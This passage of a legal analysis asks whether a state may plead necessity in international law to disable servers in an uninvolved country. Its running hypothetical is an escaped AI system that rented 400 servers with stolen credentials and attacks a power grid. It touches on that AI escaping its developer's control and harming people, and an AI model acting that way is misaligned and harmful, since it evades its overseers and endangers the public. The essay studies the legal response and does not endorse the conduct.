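How much of this protection matters depends on what the threatened state does to the servers. Suppose its cyber agency enters the hosting company's account system and suspends the accounts that the AI system opened with stolen credentials. The AI system loses access to the machines, but they are undamaged, and the company can reverse the suspension in minutes. Nobody touches the hospital records. This is probably not a use of force, and some governments would doubt that it even violates sovereignty. Necessity can cover it if the threatened state meets the other conditions.

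Now suppose the agency sends code that overwrites the servers' basic software, so that they never start again. Nothing burns or explodes, but Arimatsu and Schmitt treat a permanent loss of function as a clear breach of sovereignty, and possibly as force. The host might not lose anything essential, because the 400 machines are replaceable rented hardware. The plea would then depend largely on which group of Tallinn experts was right about force. The threatened state would also have to explain why suspending the accounts would not have worked.

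A missile strike on the building would count as force on any view. It would probably kill the night staff and destroy the patient records, which would exceed the cap even if necessity could in principle cover force. If the strike amounted to aggression, Article 26 would exclude every excuse. The threatened state would need a valid claim of self-defence or a Security Council resolution. Even if the building were empty and held no records, the plea of necessity could succeed only on a view like Vidmar's.

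### Is the operation lawful, or wrongful but excused?

Even if the threatened state stays within all these limits, lawyers disagree about whether necessity justifies the operation, making it lawful, or merely excuses it. Vidmar borrows the legal scholar Vaughan Lowe's example of people who speed to hospital in an emergency. The law could permit them to exceed the limit, or it could keep the limit for everyone and decline to prosecute them. Permission relaxes the rule and may encourage more people to speed.

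The wording of Article 25 suggests that necessity is a justification. As Opinio Juris' *Emerging Voices* (2015) observes, a "ground for precluding the wrongfulness" of an act sounds like a reason why the act is not wrong at all. The Danube judgment suggests that necessity is an excuse. The ICJ said that even if Hungary had established necessity, it would still not have complied with its treaty, though it would not have incurred responsibility. The International Law Commission avoids the choice by saying that the circumstances in this part of the Articles provide "a justification or excuse".

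Lowe argued in 1999 that the Commission could have treated such conduct as wrongful but excused. According to a summary in Oxford University Press' *Chapter 9 Key debates*, he distinguished between an injured state's right to waive its own claim and a right to release another state from its duty to obey the law. A breach concerns the wider community, not only the two states involved. In the example, the host might be satisfied with an apology and compensation, but other countries with data centres would still care whether the operation had been legal.

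Helmut Aust, whose work Lahmann discusses at length, would divide the six circumstances into two groups. Consent, self-defence and countermeasures depend on something the affected state has done, so they can make an act lawful. Necessity, distress and force majeure do not, so they should only remove responsibility for an act that remains unlawful. France, Britain and Japan were among the governments that favoured such a division while the Commission was drafting the Articles.

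The Commission rejected it. James Crawford, who guided the final draft, argued that a clear case of necessity could be more convincing than a marginal case of self-defence. Sloane objected that this confuses the strength of the facts with the principle behind the defence. Sloane seems right, because a weak claim of self-defence is still a claim to have acted lawfully.

Federica Paddeu disagrees, observing that governments which plead necessity claim that they acted lawfully, not that they should be excused for breaking the law. In her view, discomfort with calling such conduct "lawful" does not change its legal character. The text and the Commission's final decision support her argument, but Aust's argument better accounts for a blameless host, which has done nothing to lose its right to be left alone.

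### May the host resist or retaliate?

The host state needs no special permission to expel an intruder from a computer network inside its borders. In national criminal law, roughly speaking, a person must often tolerate a justified act but may resist an excused one. That distinction does not apply here because the operation takes place on the host's own territory. The Commission calls the circumstances precluding wrongfulness "a shield rather than a sword". They protect the threatened state from a claim, but they do not seem to oblige the host to tolerate the operation.

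Suppose the host's cyber agency notices foreign operators, locks them out and restores the suspended accounts. If it has not yet seen the warning, it has done nothing wrong. If it has confirmed that the servers are attacking the grid, restoring the accounts would help the attack continue and could breach its duty of due diligence. The sensible course would be to expel the operators but keep the accounts suspended, which would also end any need for the disabling operation.

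The host state probably cannot take countermeasures against a state that validly pleads necessity. Countermeasures are lawful only in response to a wrongful act, and if necessity justifies the operation, the operation is not wrongful. If necessity merely excuses the operation, it remains wrongful, but countermeasures may target only a state that is responsible for the wrongful act, and the excuse removes that responsibility. The host can still take unfriendly steps that break no rule, such as expelling diplomats.

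The host will have to decide how to respond before anyone knows whether the plea is valid. The Commission puts the burden of proof on the state that relies on necessity, so the host can demand evidence. If the host freezes the threatened state's assets and the plea later proves valid, the host will have committed a wrongful act. The danger is greater if the threatened state used force. On Vidmar's view the force would remain illegal, and if it was grave enough to be an armed attack, the host could plausibly claim self-defence against a state that also had an excuse.

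### May an ally help?

Lahmann returns to his Norwegian pipeline example to ask whether the United States could destroy the server near Moscow on Norway's behalf. Norway lacks the code to get into the server and has no time to write it, but its American allies may already have access to systems of this kind.

He thinks only a state that is itself in danger should be able to plead necessity, because the plea is so exceptional. If the AI system also threatened the grid of Norway's ally, the ally could make its own plea. Otherwise it could only help Norway, for example by giving it the code or describing weaknesses in the Russian server.

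Under Article 16, a state that helps another state commit a wrongful act is responsible if it knows the circumstances and the act would also have been wrongful had it acted itself. The Commission adds that the helper must intend to facilitate the act and that its help must contribute significantly. The legal nature of the plea matters most here, because if necessity makes Norway's operation lawful, the United States is not assisting a wrongful act. If necessity only excuses Norway, the operation is still wrongful and the United States has no excuse of its own.

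Aust would not extend the plea of necessity to states that help the state invoking it. He argues that self-defence and countermeasures uphold the legal order against a state that has broken the law, whereas necessity only responds to an outside emergency. Lahmann finds good arguments on both sides but considers the text hard to ignore, because Article 25 removes the wrongfulness of the act and Article 16 applies only to assistance with a wrongful act. He adds that a ban on help would favour states with advanced cyber agencies, though he admits that powerful states usually have such advantages anyway.

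Arimatsu and Schmitt warn that help from allies could draw powerful states into a dispute with the host. But they also see a risk in forbidding such help, because a weak state might then call the incident an armed attack so that its allies can join in collective self-defence, which could be even more dangerous.

Assisting an operation may also be hard to distinguish from carrying it out. If American engineers wrote the code, chose the target and left a Norwegian official to press a key, the host could reasonably say that the United States had carried out the operation. Under Article 16 a helper is normally responsible only for its own contribution, but a state that carries out the operation itself needs its own defence.

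Because Article 16 requires knowledge, Lahmann suggests that an endangered state might tell its ally only what the ally needs to know. If Norway's plea then failed for reasons the United States had never heard about, the United States would not be responsible. It could not escape responsibility by deliberately ignoring credible evidence of illegality. Withholding information may be legally sound, but it is bad for the host, because an ally that does not know about the hospital records cannot design its code to avoid them.

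### Who pays for the damage?

Under Article 27, a successful plea of necessity is without prejudice to compensation for any material loss the act caused. The host's claim therefore need not depend on whether the operation was justified or merely excused. Some governments disliked the idea that necessity makes an act lawful because they thought a lawful act would carry no duty to compensate, but Article 27 separates the two questions.

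The International Law Commission reasons that without the possibility of compensation, a state could shift the cost of defending its own interests onto an innocent third state, a concern that closely fits the example. Hungary accepted in the Danube case that necessity would not free it from its duty to compensate its treaty partner. But Article 27 does not say when compensation is due or how much it should be. It leaves the acting state to reach agreement with the states it has affected, which is much less than the promise of indemnity that one Commission member wanted in 1980.

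"Material loss" is also a narrow term. It would naturally include the cost of replacing the host government's wrecked servers and paying staff to restore public hospital records, but it would not include the affront to the host's sovereignty. The article is less clear about private losses, such as the income the data centre's owner loses while the building is offline, because the Commission refers to loss suffered by a state. If the plea fails, the host can instead claim full reparation for a wrongful act, which may include an apology.

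The threatened state ought to compensate a blameless host in full, because it chose the operation and gained from it while the host gained nothing. It could promise this in its first warning and offer to pay for any equipment the host's own police have to disconnect. These offers might also persuade a hesitant host government to act, and the threatened state would then not need to plead necessity.

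### When must the threatened state withdraw?

The threatened state may have to withdraw in stages, because Article 27 requires it to respect the host's sovereignty again "to the extent that" the necessity plea no longer applies. If engineers confirm that 350 of the 400 servers no longer contain any part of the system, the threatened state must release those 350 while it deals with the rest.

The state invoking necessity must also remove any hidden access it installed, even if its intelligence agency would like to keep that access in case the AI system returns. By then the host state knows about the system and has its own duty to stop it from starting again.

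## Have governments accepted necessity against uninvolved states?

Necessity is a rule of customary international law, which develops from what states do and what they believe the law allows. The threatened state would therefore have a stronger case if governments, and not only scholars, had accepted the plea against a blameless host. Eight governments have said publicly that necessity can apply to cyber operations: the Netherlands and France (2019), Germany, Japan, Norway and Switzerland (2021), Sweden (2022) and the Czech Republic (2024). CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity* collects their statements. Only Norway expressly says that a victim may act against computers in a third country.

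### What has Norway said?

The Norwegian government's *Norwegian Positions on Selected Questions of International Law Relating to Cyberspace* (2021) gives an example close to the case of the 400 servers. If an internationally wrongful cyber operation uses infrastructure in a third country, the injured state may under certain conditions launch its own operation to "destroy or disrupt" that infrastructure, even if this violates the third country's sovereignty. Norway says the injured state does not have to attribute the first operation to a particular state. Lahmann expects the lack of an attribution requirement to make the plea particularly useful to smaller states, including the Nordic countries, that lack the capacity or political will to monitor hostile networks and identify attackers quickly.

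Norway regards sovereignty as a binding rule that protects private as well as government infrastructure. It therefore accepts that the victim's operation may breach an obligation to the third country, and offers necessity as the justification.

However, Norway's example uses the words "internationally wrongful", which under the Articles on State Responsibility can describe only a state's conduct. Read literally, the example covers a victim that knows some state has attacked it but not which one. It would not cover an AI system that acts on its own. But Norway introduces the example with "for instance", and its general rule requires only a grave and imminent peril, "whether cyber in nature or not". The threatened state could rely on that general rule, but it should not claim that Norway's example describes its case.

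Norway also limits what the victim may do. It recognises three exceptions to the ban on force (consent, Security Council authorisation and self-defence), and necessity is not one of them. In its view, digital sabotage of a power grid or telecommunications network could amount to force if it severely disrupted the functioning of the state. Suspending the AI system's accounts would fall well below that level. Shutting down a data centre that a whole region's communications depended on might reach it, and Norway would then presumably reject a plea of necessity.

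Norway has not distanced itself from its 2021 position paper. According to CCDCOE's *National position of Norway (2021)*, a law journal republished the paper in July 2023 with an introduction by an adviser at the Norwegian foreign ministry. If an AI system on servers in Oslo threatened Denmark's grid, Danish lawyers could quote the paper's example against Norway.

### How do the other seven governments compare?

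The Netherlands takes the position closest to Norway's. It says a state can invoke necessity without determining the precise origin of the damage or whether another state is responsible. It does not mention servers in a third country, but a victim state that does not know who is responsible can hardly guarantee that its response will affect only that party.

The Dutch government is also the most specific about essential interests, naming the electricity grid, water supply and banking system. Harm that is only "an impediment or inconvenience" does not justify the plea. Losing almost the entire internet or suffering severe shocks to financial markets might justify it, even without physical damage. The Dutch text is inconsistent about how far the host is protected. It first rules out "serious interference" with another state's essential interests, but later omits "serious". Under the second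 wording, even a brief interruption to the host's hospitals might defeat the plea. The first wording matches Article 25 and is probably what the government meant.

Germany expressly contemplates "active counter-operations" when the conditions for countermeasures and self-defence are not met. It would identify an essential interest by either the importance of the infrastructure or the type of harm. Protecting citizens from serious physical harm always qualifies, so an AI system's attack on a small chemical plant could threaten an essential interest even if the plant were on no list of critical infrastructure. Germany allows a state to act before it has clearly established where an attack came from, but expects it to keep trying to find out.

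France is more guarded and "does not rule out" pleading distress or necessity. Any measures it took would be peaceful and would not seriously harm a vital interest of the state concerned. France also describes its decision to respond as political and not automatic. Like Norway, it refers to a cyberattack "in breach of international law", a phrase that does not easily fit an AI system that no state controls.

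The other four say less. The Czech Republic requires evidence of the peril that is reasonably available at the time, but the victim need not have assessed the total damage first. Sweden expects necessity to be available "only rarely", and Switzerland says in general terms that the narrow exceptions in the law of state responsibility may apply to cyber operations. On necessity, Japan only refers to the conditions in Article 25, and it warns that whether each of the Articles reflects customary law needs close examination.

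The table compares the eight positions. Except for Norway's view on force, it covers only the passages on necessity that CCDCOE quotes.

| State | May an uninvolved state be affected? | What is an essential interest? | How grave must the harm be? | Is force excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway (2021) | Yes, if infrastructure in a third country is used | No definition | Grave and imminent | Yes, by its separate list of exceptions to the ban on force |
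| Netherlands (2019) | Not expressly, but the victim need not know who is responsible | Includes electricity, water and banking | More than inconvenience; need not be physical | Not mentioned |
| France (2019) | Not expressly | A "vital interest", without examples | Serious and imminent, below an armed attack | Measures "remain peaceful" |
| Germany (2021) | Not expressly, but the origin may still be unclear | Depends on the infrastructure or the type of harm | Less grave if the interest is more important; need not be physical | Not mentioned |
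| Japan (2021) | Refers to Article 25 | Refers to Article 25 | Refers to Article 25 | Not mentioned |
| Switzerland (2021) | Not mentioned | No definition | Grave and imminent | Not mentioned |
| Sweden (2022) | Not mentioned | No definition | Grave and imminent | Not mentioned |
| Czech Republic (2024) | Not expressly, but no other state's essential interests may be seriously impaired | No definition | Grave and imminent; need not be physical | Not mentioned |

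CCDCOE concludes that necessity can justify violating the rights of states that are not responsible for the danger. This is a fair inference from Article 25, but a government that endorses the article in one sentence may never have considered what it would mean for a blameless host state.

The governments also describe the effect of the plea differently. The Czech Republic says that a state that meets the conditions "acts in conformity with international law", and the Netherlands calls necessity a justification. Sweden says that necessity may "excuse" non-performance, and Norway describes an act that is in principle a breach but does not make the state responsible. These governments may not have intended to take sides in the scholarly debate about justification and excuse. If they did, an ally that helped with a disabling operation would be safer relying on the Czech view than on the Swedish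 one.

### Which governments have said nothing?

Most governments that have published a view on international law in cyberspace are missing from CCDCOE's list of positions that address necessity. Shin (2025), in *사이버 공간에서의 국제법 적용에 관한 한국 정부 입장의 현재와 미래*, counts 33 states and two regional organisations, the European Union and the African Union, that had published positions by July 2025. CCDCOE's list includes neither organisation's common position.

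It lists no position from 2025 either, although at least two governments published one that year. *States' Discourse on Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (Delerue, 2025) cites one by Colombia from February, and South Korea presented its first in July. Shin's opening summary mentions sovereignty, the use of force and state responsibility among its subjects, but not necessity.

CCDCOE also lists no statement on necessity from the United States, the United Kingdom, China or Russia. All except China contributed, as Norway did, to the United Nations' *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021). The UK's statement mentions "necessity", but as a limit on self-defence. The UK objected to the plea of necessity while the International Law Commission was drafting it, but that objection does not establish its view on cyber operations today.

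This silence is neither acceptance nor rejection. Britain and the United States may be silent because pleading necessity implies that the operation would otherwise have been unlawful. A government that denies or doubts that remote intrusions violate sovereignty may not want to imply that. China has less reason to worry about this, since it says that unauthorised entry into another state's networks can breach sovereignty. Digital Watch reports that China and Russia argued in UN talks for new legal instruments, so they may see little point in elaborating an existing doctrine.

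The eight statements are better evidence that the plea of necessity applies in cyberspace than that states generally accept it against a blameless host. Seven of the eight governments are European, and all eight wrote mainly about what they could do as victims. Their statements still carry some weight because they accepted a rule that others could use against their own data centres. But a threatened state that had to enter servers in Kenya or Brazil could not assume that the host government shared Norway's view of the plea.

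### Has any state acted on the plea?

No state appears to have publicly justified a real cyber operation by necessity. Japan has come closest, with a programme for which its advisers had the plea in mind. Since 1 October 2026, Japanese police and armed forces have been able to break into servers and delete harmful programs when they detect signs of a cyberattack, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan launches active cyberdefense program* (2026). TV Asahi's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (2026) reports that a senior administration figure told reporters this was comparable, in cyberspace, to the ability to strike enemy bases.

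The programme follows the advice of a government panel from November 2024. Jiji Press' *政府有識者会議、通信監視へ法整備を 日本・外国間も対象* summarises the panel's view that Japan could disable an attacker's server even if this might violate another state's sovereignty, as long as it stayed within international law, for example because there was no other way to avert a grave danger. Japan's Cabinet Secretariat's *テーマ別会合「アクセス・無害化措置」（第１回）議論の概要* records a comment that attackers relay their traffic through uninvolved countries, so it is uncertain who is attacking and important to cooperate with those countries.

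In *「能動的サイバー防御」導入と国際法上の評価*, a study for the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, Yamaguchi (2025) quotes the panel's view that necessity would be easier to invoke in practice than countermeasures, partly because Japan would not have to prove an earlier wrongful act. Yamaguchi warns that the "only way" condition will still be hard to prove and, like Lahmann, recommends response plans that start with milder steps.

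Under the Japanese procedure, an independent committee must normally approve an operation in advance, or review it afterwards if there is no time. For servers abroad, the agency must first consult the foreign minister, and it must notify whoever manages the machine. The government told parliament that it did not expect to cause physical damage or loss of function. Yamaguchi does not describe a separate duty to ask the host's government for help, though the foreign minister could presumably insist on it.

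Japan may also take a broad view of when a peril is imminent. In parliament, the government gave the example of malware that has infected ordinary internet-connected devices but not yet activated. The devices regularly contact the attacker's server, so the attacker could start an attack at any time. Yamaguchi thinks this could be imminent enough for necessity, although he cites earlier research that doubts this when nobody knows what would trigger the malware or how much harm it would do. If other states accepted his view, a threatened state would have a better case for acting against an AI system that had copied itself but not yet attacked anything. Under the International Law Commission's stricter approach, the danger would probably still be too contingent to count as imminent.

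Japan has a programme, but it has not yet publicly tested its legal argument in an operation against a foreign host. Yamaguchi expects Japan's conduct to help shape the law, but says Japan will have to disclose some information for that to happen. He suggests that after an operation against a foreign state body, Japan should publish its reasons and legal assessment. A secret operation would do much less to show that other governments accept the plea, since a host cannot object to an operation it never learns of.

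The American operations that Yamaguchi describes do not show that governments accept necessity against uninvolved states. In one, the FBI removed malicious software from routers that hackers linked to China had used to disguise their traffic. It had tested the removal command on the relevant models, and owners could reverse some of the protective changes by restarting their routers. This care makes the operation a useful model for suspending an AI system without damaging hospital records. But although the FBI identified infected routers around the world, it sent the command only to those in the United States, so it did not need an excuse for entering another state's territory.

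In another operation, the US military's Cyber Command took a Russian disinformation organisation offline around the 2018 midterm elections, according to press reports. The organisation had reportedly interfered in the 2016 election, so Russia was hardly a blameless host. Yamaguchi does not mention any American plea of necessity. The operation is therefore evidence that states disable computers abroad, but not that they think necessity permits it.

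No government appears to have applied the plea to an AI system either. None of the eight statements mentions an AI system, and the incidents of 2026 gave governments little occasion to apply the plea to one.

Under Japan's new law, the armed forces may act to protect critical infrastructure only against an especially organised and planned attack by someone outside Japan. Yamaguchi takes this to mean foreign state bodies and state-supported groups, so an AI system that nobody directed would fit that description poorly. The police power depends instead on an urgent risk of serious harm to life, health or property. If the 400 servers were threatening Japan's grid, the police would probably have the clearer authority under Japanese law. Japan would still need a justification under international law.

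### How does the debate about AI sovereignty affect the plea?

Governments' views on foreign intrusions may change as they come to depend on their own AI systems. Kurosaki (2026) discusses this pressure in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*. He defines AI sovereignty as a state's ability to develop, use and control AI, including the data, computers and models behind it, without foreign dependence or manipulation. He reports that more than 50 countries had launched nearly 130 initiatives to build such capabilities by January 2026.

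Kurosaki, a Japanese professor of international law who has advised his government, divides states into three groups. France and the African Union hold that a state violates another country's sovereignty whenever it accesses computers there without authorisation. Most Western governments also require some harmful effect, such as physical damage or loss of function. Britain, which recognises no separate rule of sovereignty, and the United States, which has avoided a clear position, keep more freedom to operate in foreign networks.

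This freedom puts countries with valuable AI systems at risk. A foreign agency could copy an advanced model's weights without disrupting the model. Under a test based on harmful effects, the theft might not violate sovereignty. Britain's rule against coercive intervention would not obviously help, because the thief has not forced the government to do anything. Corrupting a model's training data raises a similar problem, since the damage may stay hidden for months or years. Kurosaki thinks these risks will push states towards the French and African view that unauthorised access is enough to violate sovereignty.

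His prediction is plausible, but most of his evidence that AI is driving the change comes from strategies, export controls and political declarations, and he accepts that domestic legislation alone does not show what a state thinks international law is. Yamaguchi notes that Germany and Canada still consider intrusions with negligible effects lawful. Japan has just started a programme that relies partly on the freedom to carry out such intrusions.

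If the stricter view prevailed, the threatened state would need a legal excuse even for suspending the AI system's accounts, because it could no longer argue that such a small intrusion did not violate the host's sovereignty. The host might also suspect that a foreign agency entering an AI data centre wanted to copy the models there, especially if the two countries were competitors.

Kurosaki calls necessity "narrow and contested" and doubts that it would help a state whose AI infrastructure had been secretly compromised, because hidden damage rarely establishes a grave and imminent peril. The threatened state has much clearer evidence of its peril. But a government that adopted the strict rule to protect its own data centres would have fewer alternatives to pleading necessity if an AI system attacked it from data centres in another state.

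## Can a state plead necessity if it helped create the danger?

If the company that built the AI system were based in the threatened state rather than a third country, that state would have a further problem. Article 25(2)(b) bars a state from pleading necessity if it "has contributed to the situation of necessity".

This version is probably more realistic, because the countries best able to disable a system on foreign servers are often those where companies build such systems. The United States has OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and its military has Cyber Command. A small country with no AI industry could more easily show that it had not contributed to the danger, but it might be unable to reach the servers.

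A government can also order a company on its own territory to hand over technical records or use whatever control it still has over the system. The government would have to try this before entering the host's servers.

### How much must a state have contributed?

The International Court of Justice applied the rule in the Danube case. Hungary's plea had already failed on other conditions, but the Court added that Hungary could not have relied on necessity even if it had proved an emergency, because it "had helped, by act or omission" to bring the emergency about. Many scientific studies of the project already existed when Hungary signed the 1977 treaty. Hungary asked to slow the work in 1983, mainly for economic reasons, then asked to speed it up in 1989 and suspended its part of the project three months later.

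Signing a treaty and asking a partner to build faster are lawful acts. A state can therefore contribute to an emergency without breaking any rule, and the host would not have to show that the threatened state had breached an obligation. The judgment gives less guidance on how large the contribution must be. Manton (2016), in *Necessity in International Law*, complains that the word "help" does little to define the limits of the rule.

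The International Law Commission later said that a state's contribution bars the plea only if it is "sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral". Without some threshold, the plea would hardly ever succeed, since most governments contribute in some way to their own emergencies. But the Commission worded this bar more categorically than the equivalent rules for force majeure and distress, because it wanted necessity to be more limited.

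Most decisions on this question come from arbitrations in which foreign investors sued Argentina over its emergency measures during the economic crisis. The *Suez* tribunal blamed excessive public spending, inefficient tax collection and slow reactions to early warnings, among other things. The *National Grid* tribunal thought Argentina's policies had created "fertile ground" for the crisis. In *EDF*, according to Manton, the tribunal relied on little more than a former president's admission in a newspaper column.

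Diamond (2021), in *The Impossibility of Noncontribution*, counts only two tribunals that found Argentina had met this condition. He also observes that nothing limits how far back a tribunal may look, and the *Enron* tribunal considered policies whose effects had built up for a decade. A host could likewise argue that the threatened state contributed to the danger by giving the AI company a tax break eight years ago. The tax break should count as peripheral, but the cases offer no clear rule for treating it that way.

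### Must the state be at fault?

The Commission's commentary does not mention fault, although earlier drafts of the Articles did. Lahmann reports that Federica Paddeu and Michael Waibel, in *Necessity 20 Years On*, would require at least some fault, such as negligence.

Tribunals disagree about what counts as contributing to the danger. In *Impregilo*, the majority held that a state can contribute through "well-intended but ill-conceived policies". The *Urbaser* tribunal required more, namely that the state acted towards the emergency or knew that its policies would lead to one. The *Continental Casualty* tribunal, which was applying a clause in an investment treaty rather than Article 25, asked whether Argentina had behaved reasonably and gave weight to the International Monetary Fund's support for Argentina's policies.

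The committee that annulled the *Enron* award criticised the arbitrators for adopting an economist's opinion without deciding what the legal test was. It said that even a tiny, unforeseeable contribution to the danger would defeat the plea on the most literal reading of the rule. It thought the arbitrators should have considered whether the rule required deliberate, reckless or negligent conduct, or something less.

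Manton would bar the plea only if the state deliberately created the emergency, either intending it or knowing it was virtually certain to follow. He points out that tribunals and governments barely mentioned non-contribution before the Argentine cases. In the *Orinoco* case of 1905, Venezuela succeeded with what was in substance a plea of necessity, even though it had made what the arbitrators called a "grave error" by granting a French company rights over disputed territory. Manton gives Zimbabwe as an example of a state whose plea should fail, because its government had supported the farm invasions that led to the emergency it later pleaded.

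His view is better understood as a proposal to change the present rule than as a reading of it. The International Court of Justice did not ask whether Hungary had wanted an environmental emergency. It said that Hungary was "presumably aware" of the known facts when it signed the treaty, which fits a negligence test reasonably well.

### What if a private company released the system?

Article 25(2)(b) concerns the state's own conduct. If a private company trained the system, lost control of it through poor security and told nobody, the loss of control is not the state's conduct, and the threatened state could still plead necessity.

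The state pleading necessity would be in a much worse position if it had known of the escape. Suppose the company told a regulator three weeks ago that the system had escaped, and the regulator filed the report without reading it. The Court's phrase "by act or omission" covers that failure, which gave the system three weeks to rent servers and find a way into the grid. A three-hour delay while officials checked the report would be a much weaker basis for refusing the plea. Since OpenAI itself was slow to understand the incidents of 2026, a government could often credibly say that it had known nothing.

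The state's conduct during the emergency may count too. The *National Grid* tribunal held that Argentina had made its crisis worse after it began. By the same reasoning, a threatened state might lose an otherwise good plea if it ordered the company to keep the escape secret and the host state therefore learned of the system too late to switch it off.

### Is weak regulation a contribution?

The host could argue that the threatened state let the company build a dangerous system without a licence, inspections or any duty to report accidents. The stricter Argentine awards would support this argument, because lax rules can also be "fertile ground" for an emergency.

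Brigitte Stern, an arbitrator who disagreed with the majority in two of those cases, used an example that suits AI well when she asked whether the United States should be responsible for the worldwide subprime mortgage crisis because its securities regulator had not watched the banks closely enough. She plainly thought this would go too far, and she held that tribunals should not lightly assume that a state has contributed to a crisis in a market economy.

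The host would have a better argument if the threatened state had broken a duty to regulate. Diamond, writing about pandemics, suggests that if a state breached a duty meant to prevent an emergency, a tribunal could treat the breach as evidence that the state contributed to the emergency. His example is a government that made no preparations, although the International Health Regulations required them. If Druzin and colleagues are right that states must already regulate catastrophic risks from AI, a government that had ignored those risks would be in much the same position.

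Druzin and colleagues mention two American decisions that a host might cite. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill on the safe development of the most advanced AI models, and the Trump administration revoked an earlier executive order on AI standards. Both could count as acts of the United States, since the attribution rules also cover regional governments.

However, the host would have to connect such a decision to the blackout. A vetoed bill is weak evidence unless it would have required the safeguard that failed. Diamond thinks his own argument makes the condition almost impossible to satisfy, and that the rule is therefore unsound. If generally lax regulation were enough to bar the plea, probably no country with a large AI industry could invoke necessity, since a determined lawyer can find a gap in any system of regulation.

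A specific decision is more damaging to the plea. Suppose the regulator knew that the company had failed to contain the system in two tests, and still exempted the company from a third. The host could then identify the decision that let the system out, and the threatened state could hardly deny its negligence.

### What if the government paid for the system or built it?

A state can contribute to an emergency through its own acts, such as funding, even if the AI system's conduct is not attributable to it. A small university grant that supported some of the underlying research would be peripheral, but it would be hard to say that of a defence contract under which the state paid for most of the training, asked for the ability to attack power grids and told the company to leave out its usual safeguards.

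If a state's military laboratory built the system, ran it and lost control of it, the state contributed to the danger about as directly as it could. The plea would fail under the Commission's test, and also under a negligence test if the laboratory had been careless. On Manton's view the state could still plead necessity, because it never meant to black out its own cities. This result is uncomfortable because a government could build a weapon for use against foreign power grids, guard it badly, and then have a legal defence for breaking into an innocent country's data centre to save its own grid.

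The burden of proof is particularly important when the project is secret, because the host cannot find out what happened inside a foreign military laboratory. In *LG&E*, the tribunal expected the investor to prove that Argentina had contributed to the crisis. Manton criticises this for reversing the usual burden. If the threatened state refused to disclose its contracts with the developer, a tribunal should be slow to accept that the state had played no substantial part in creating the danger.

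### What if the grid was badly protected?

Poor security can complicate a plea of necessity even if the developer is in another country, as in the original example. Suppose the AI system entered the grid through a flaw that the operator could have repaired 18 months earlier. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 takes the lenient view that a "mere failure to take preventive measures" does not bar the plea.

Lahmann finds the experts' reasons for this unclear. He argues that a state's complete negligence should defeat the plea if it helped cause the peril, because governments have long agreed on what basic protection involves. In 2004, a UN General Assembly resolution listed 11 elements of such protection, including emergency warning networks, staff training and contingency plans. In 2015, a UN expert group added a voluntary norm on protecting critical infrastructure. Lahmann would consider whether a state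 had complied with such norms, without deciding whether they are binding.

The two positions may be closer than they look. The word "mere" could cover a missed software update without covering a government that had never done anything to protect its grid. Lahmann accepts that perfect security is impossible and that a tribunal should take a state's resources into account. He requires fault partly because a test based on causation alone would put poor countries at a disadvantage.

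Lahmann's position and the Manual's would still differ on a rich state that knew for years that its grid was exposed and did nothing. Lahmann has the better argument here, because the Court's test in the Danube case includes omissions and the Manual gives no clear reason to exclude this one.

If the grid operator is a private company, its failure to install an update is not automatically the state's failure. A government that had set security standards, inspected operators and maintained an emergency team could normally still plead necessity, even if one operator had broken the rules. Its plea would be much weaker if its inspectors had repeatedly reported the flaw and it had responded by cutting their budget. But if the AI system had entered through a different flaw that nobody knew about, the missing update would not have caused the peril.

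A threatened state's bad security may count against it when deciding whether it contributed to the danger, but it does not count again under the "only way" condition. Lahmann explains that this condition depends on the options available once the peril has become grave and imminent, so it doesn't matter that the state could have repaired the flaw earlier.

### Does the rule leave a guilty state unable to prevent a disaster?

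West Germany raised this objection at the United Nations in 1980, with a variation on the *Torrey Canyon*. Suppose an oil tanker had run aground because the coastal state had put too few lights or warnings on a newly discovered reef. West Germany thought it would be unfair to forbid that state to bomb the tanker to save its coast, unless it had caused the accident deliberately. Roberto Ago, who first drafted the article, had similar doubts about denying the plea to a government whose lax financial policy had led to extreme danger.

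The result could be harsher with AI. Suppose the system that escaped from the military laboratory also threatens the grids of four neighbouring countries, and only the laboratory's engineers know how to stop it. The text makes no exception for a state that helped create the danger but wants to protect others. The people who would lose electricity did not choose the laboratory's security policy, and most of them live in countries that had nothing to do with the laboratory.

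One reply is that a neighbour could act instead. Each of the four can plead necessity itself if it did not contribute to the danger, and the laboratory could supply the code it needs, although lawyers disagree about whether such help is lawful. This would not work if the neighbours lacked the skill to use the code in time, or if the state that helped create the danger were the only one threatened by it.

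The state could also ask for the host's consent, which it can rely on even if it caused the emergency. To persuade the host, it can explain what the system is, show the host's engineers how to stop it and promise to pay for the damage. It might have to admit to a secret weapons programme, but avoiding embarrassment is a poor reason to ignore the host's rights.

If neither course is possible, the guilty state can disable the servers anyway and accept responsibility, since Article 25(2)(b) denies it a defence. It would owe the host full reparation and might face countermeasures if it refused. Even a successful plea can leave a state owing compensation, so the additional burden might be modest compared with a week without electricity. The stronger objection is that an operation almost everyone wanted would be unlawful. Allies might also refuse to help, because they would be assisting a wrongful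 act.

Manton would rather let all states except deliberate wrongdoers plead necessity, and rely on compensation to stop those states from profiting. He doubts that the present rule deters bad policy, because the officials responsible seldom suffer the consequences and the state is usually the main victim. This argument is more convincing for Argentina, which suffered badly in its own crisis, than for a country that gained tax revenue or military advantage from a dangerous AI system and now wants to stop it in a way that harms another country. Compensation also may not prevent profit, because Article 27 leaves the amount to be negotiated.

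A negligence test seems the fairest compromise. A government could still plead necessity if its AI companies had deceived it, but not if it had carelessly lost control of its own weapon. In the second case, it could still act to save its grid, but it would have to admit that it had wronged the host.

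## Why is the plea easy to abuse, and what would restrain it?

A government that takes a countermeasure accuses another state of breaking the law, and the accused state can answer. In the air travel dispute, France knew what it had refused Pan Am, and anyone could compare the refusal with the agreement between the two countries. A government that pleads necessity instead describes a danger to itself, says it had no other way to avert it, and acts before anyone can review the description. The host state cannot defeat the plea by showing that it obeyed the law, because Article 25 does not require the host to have done anything wrong. The host's best evidence is about its own conduct, so that evidence is mostly irrelevant.

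The difference is one of degree, since a state can also invent a breach, for instance by claiming that a rival's intelligence service secretly directs a group of hackers. But it must then call on the rival to comply, so the rival learns of the accusation. If the accusation is true, the rival can end the countermeasure by complying. Article 25 does not expressly require any such exchange.

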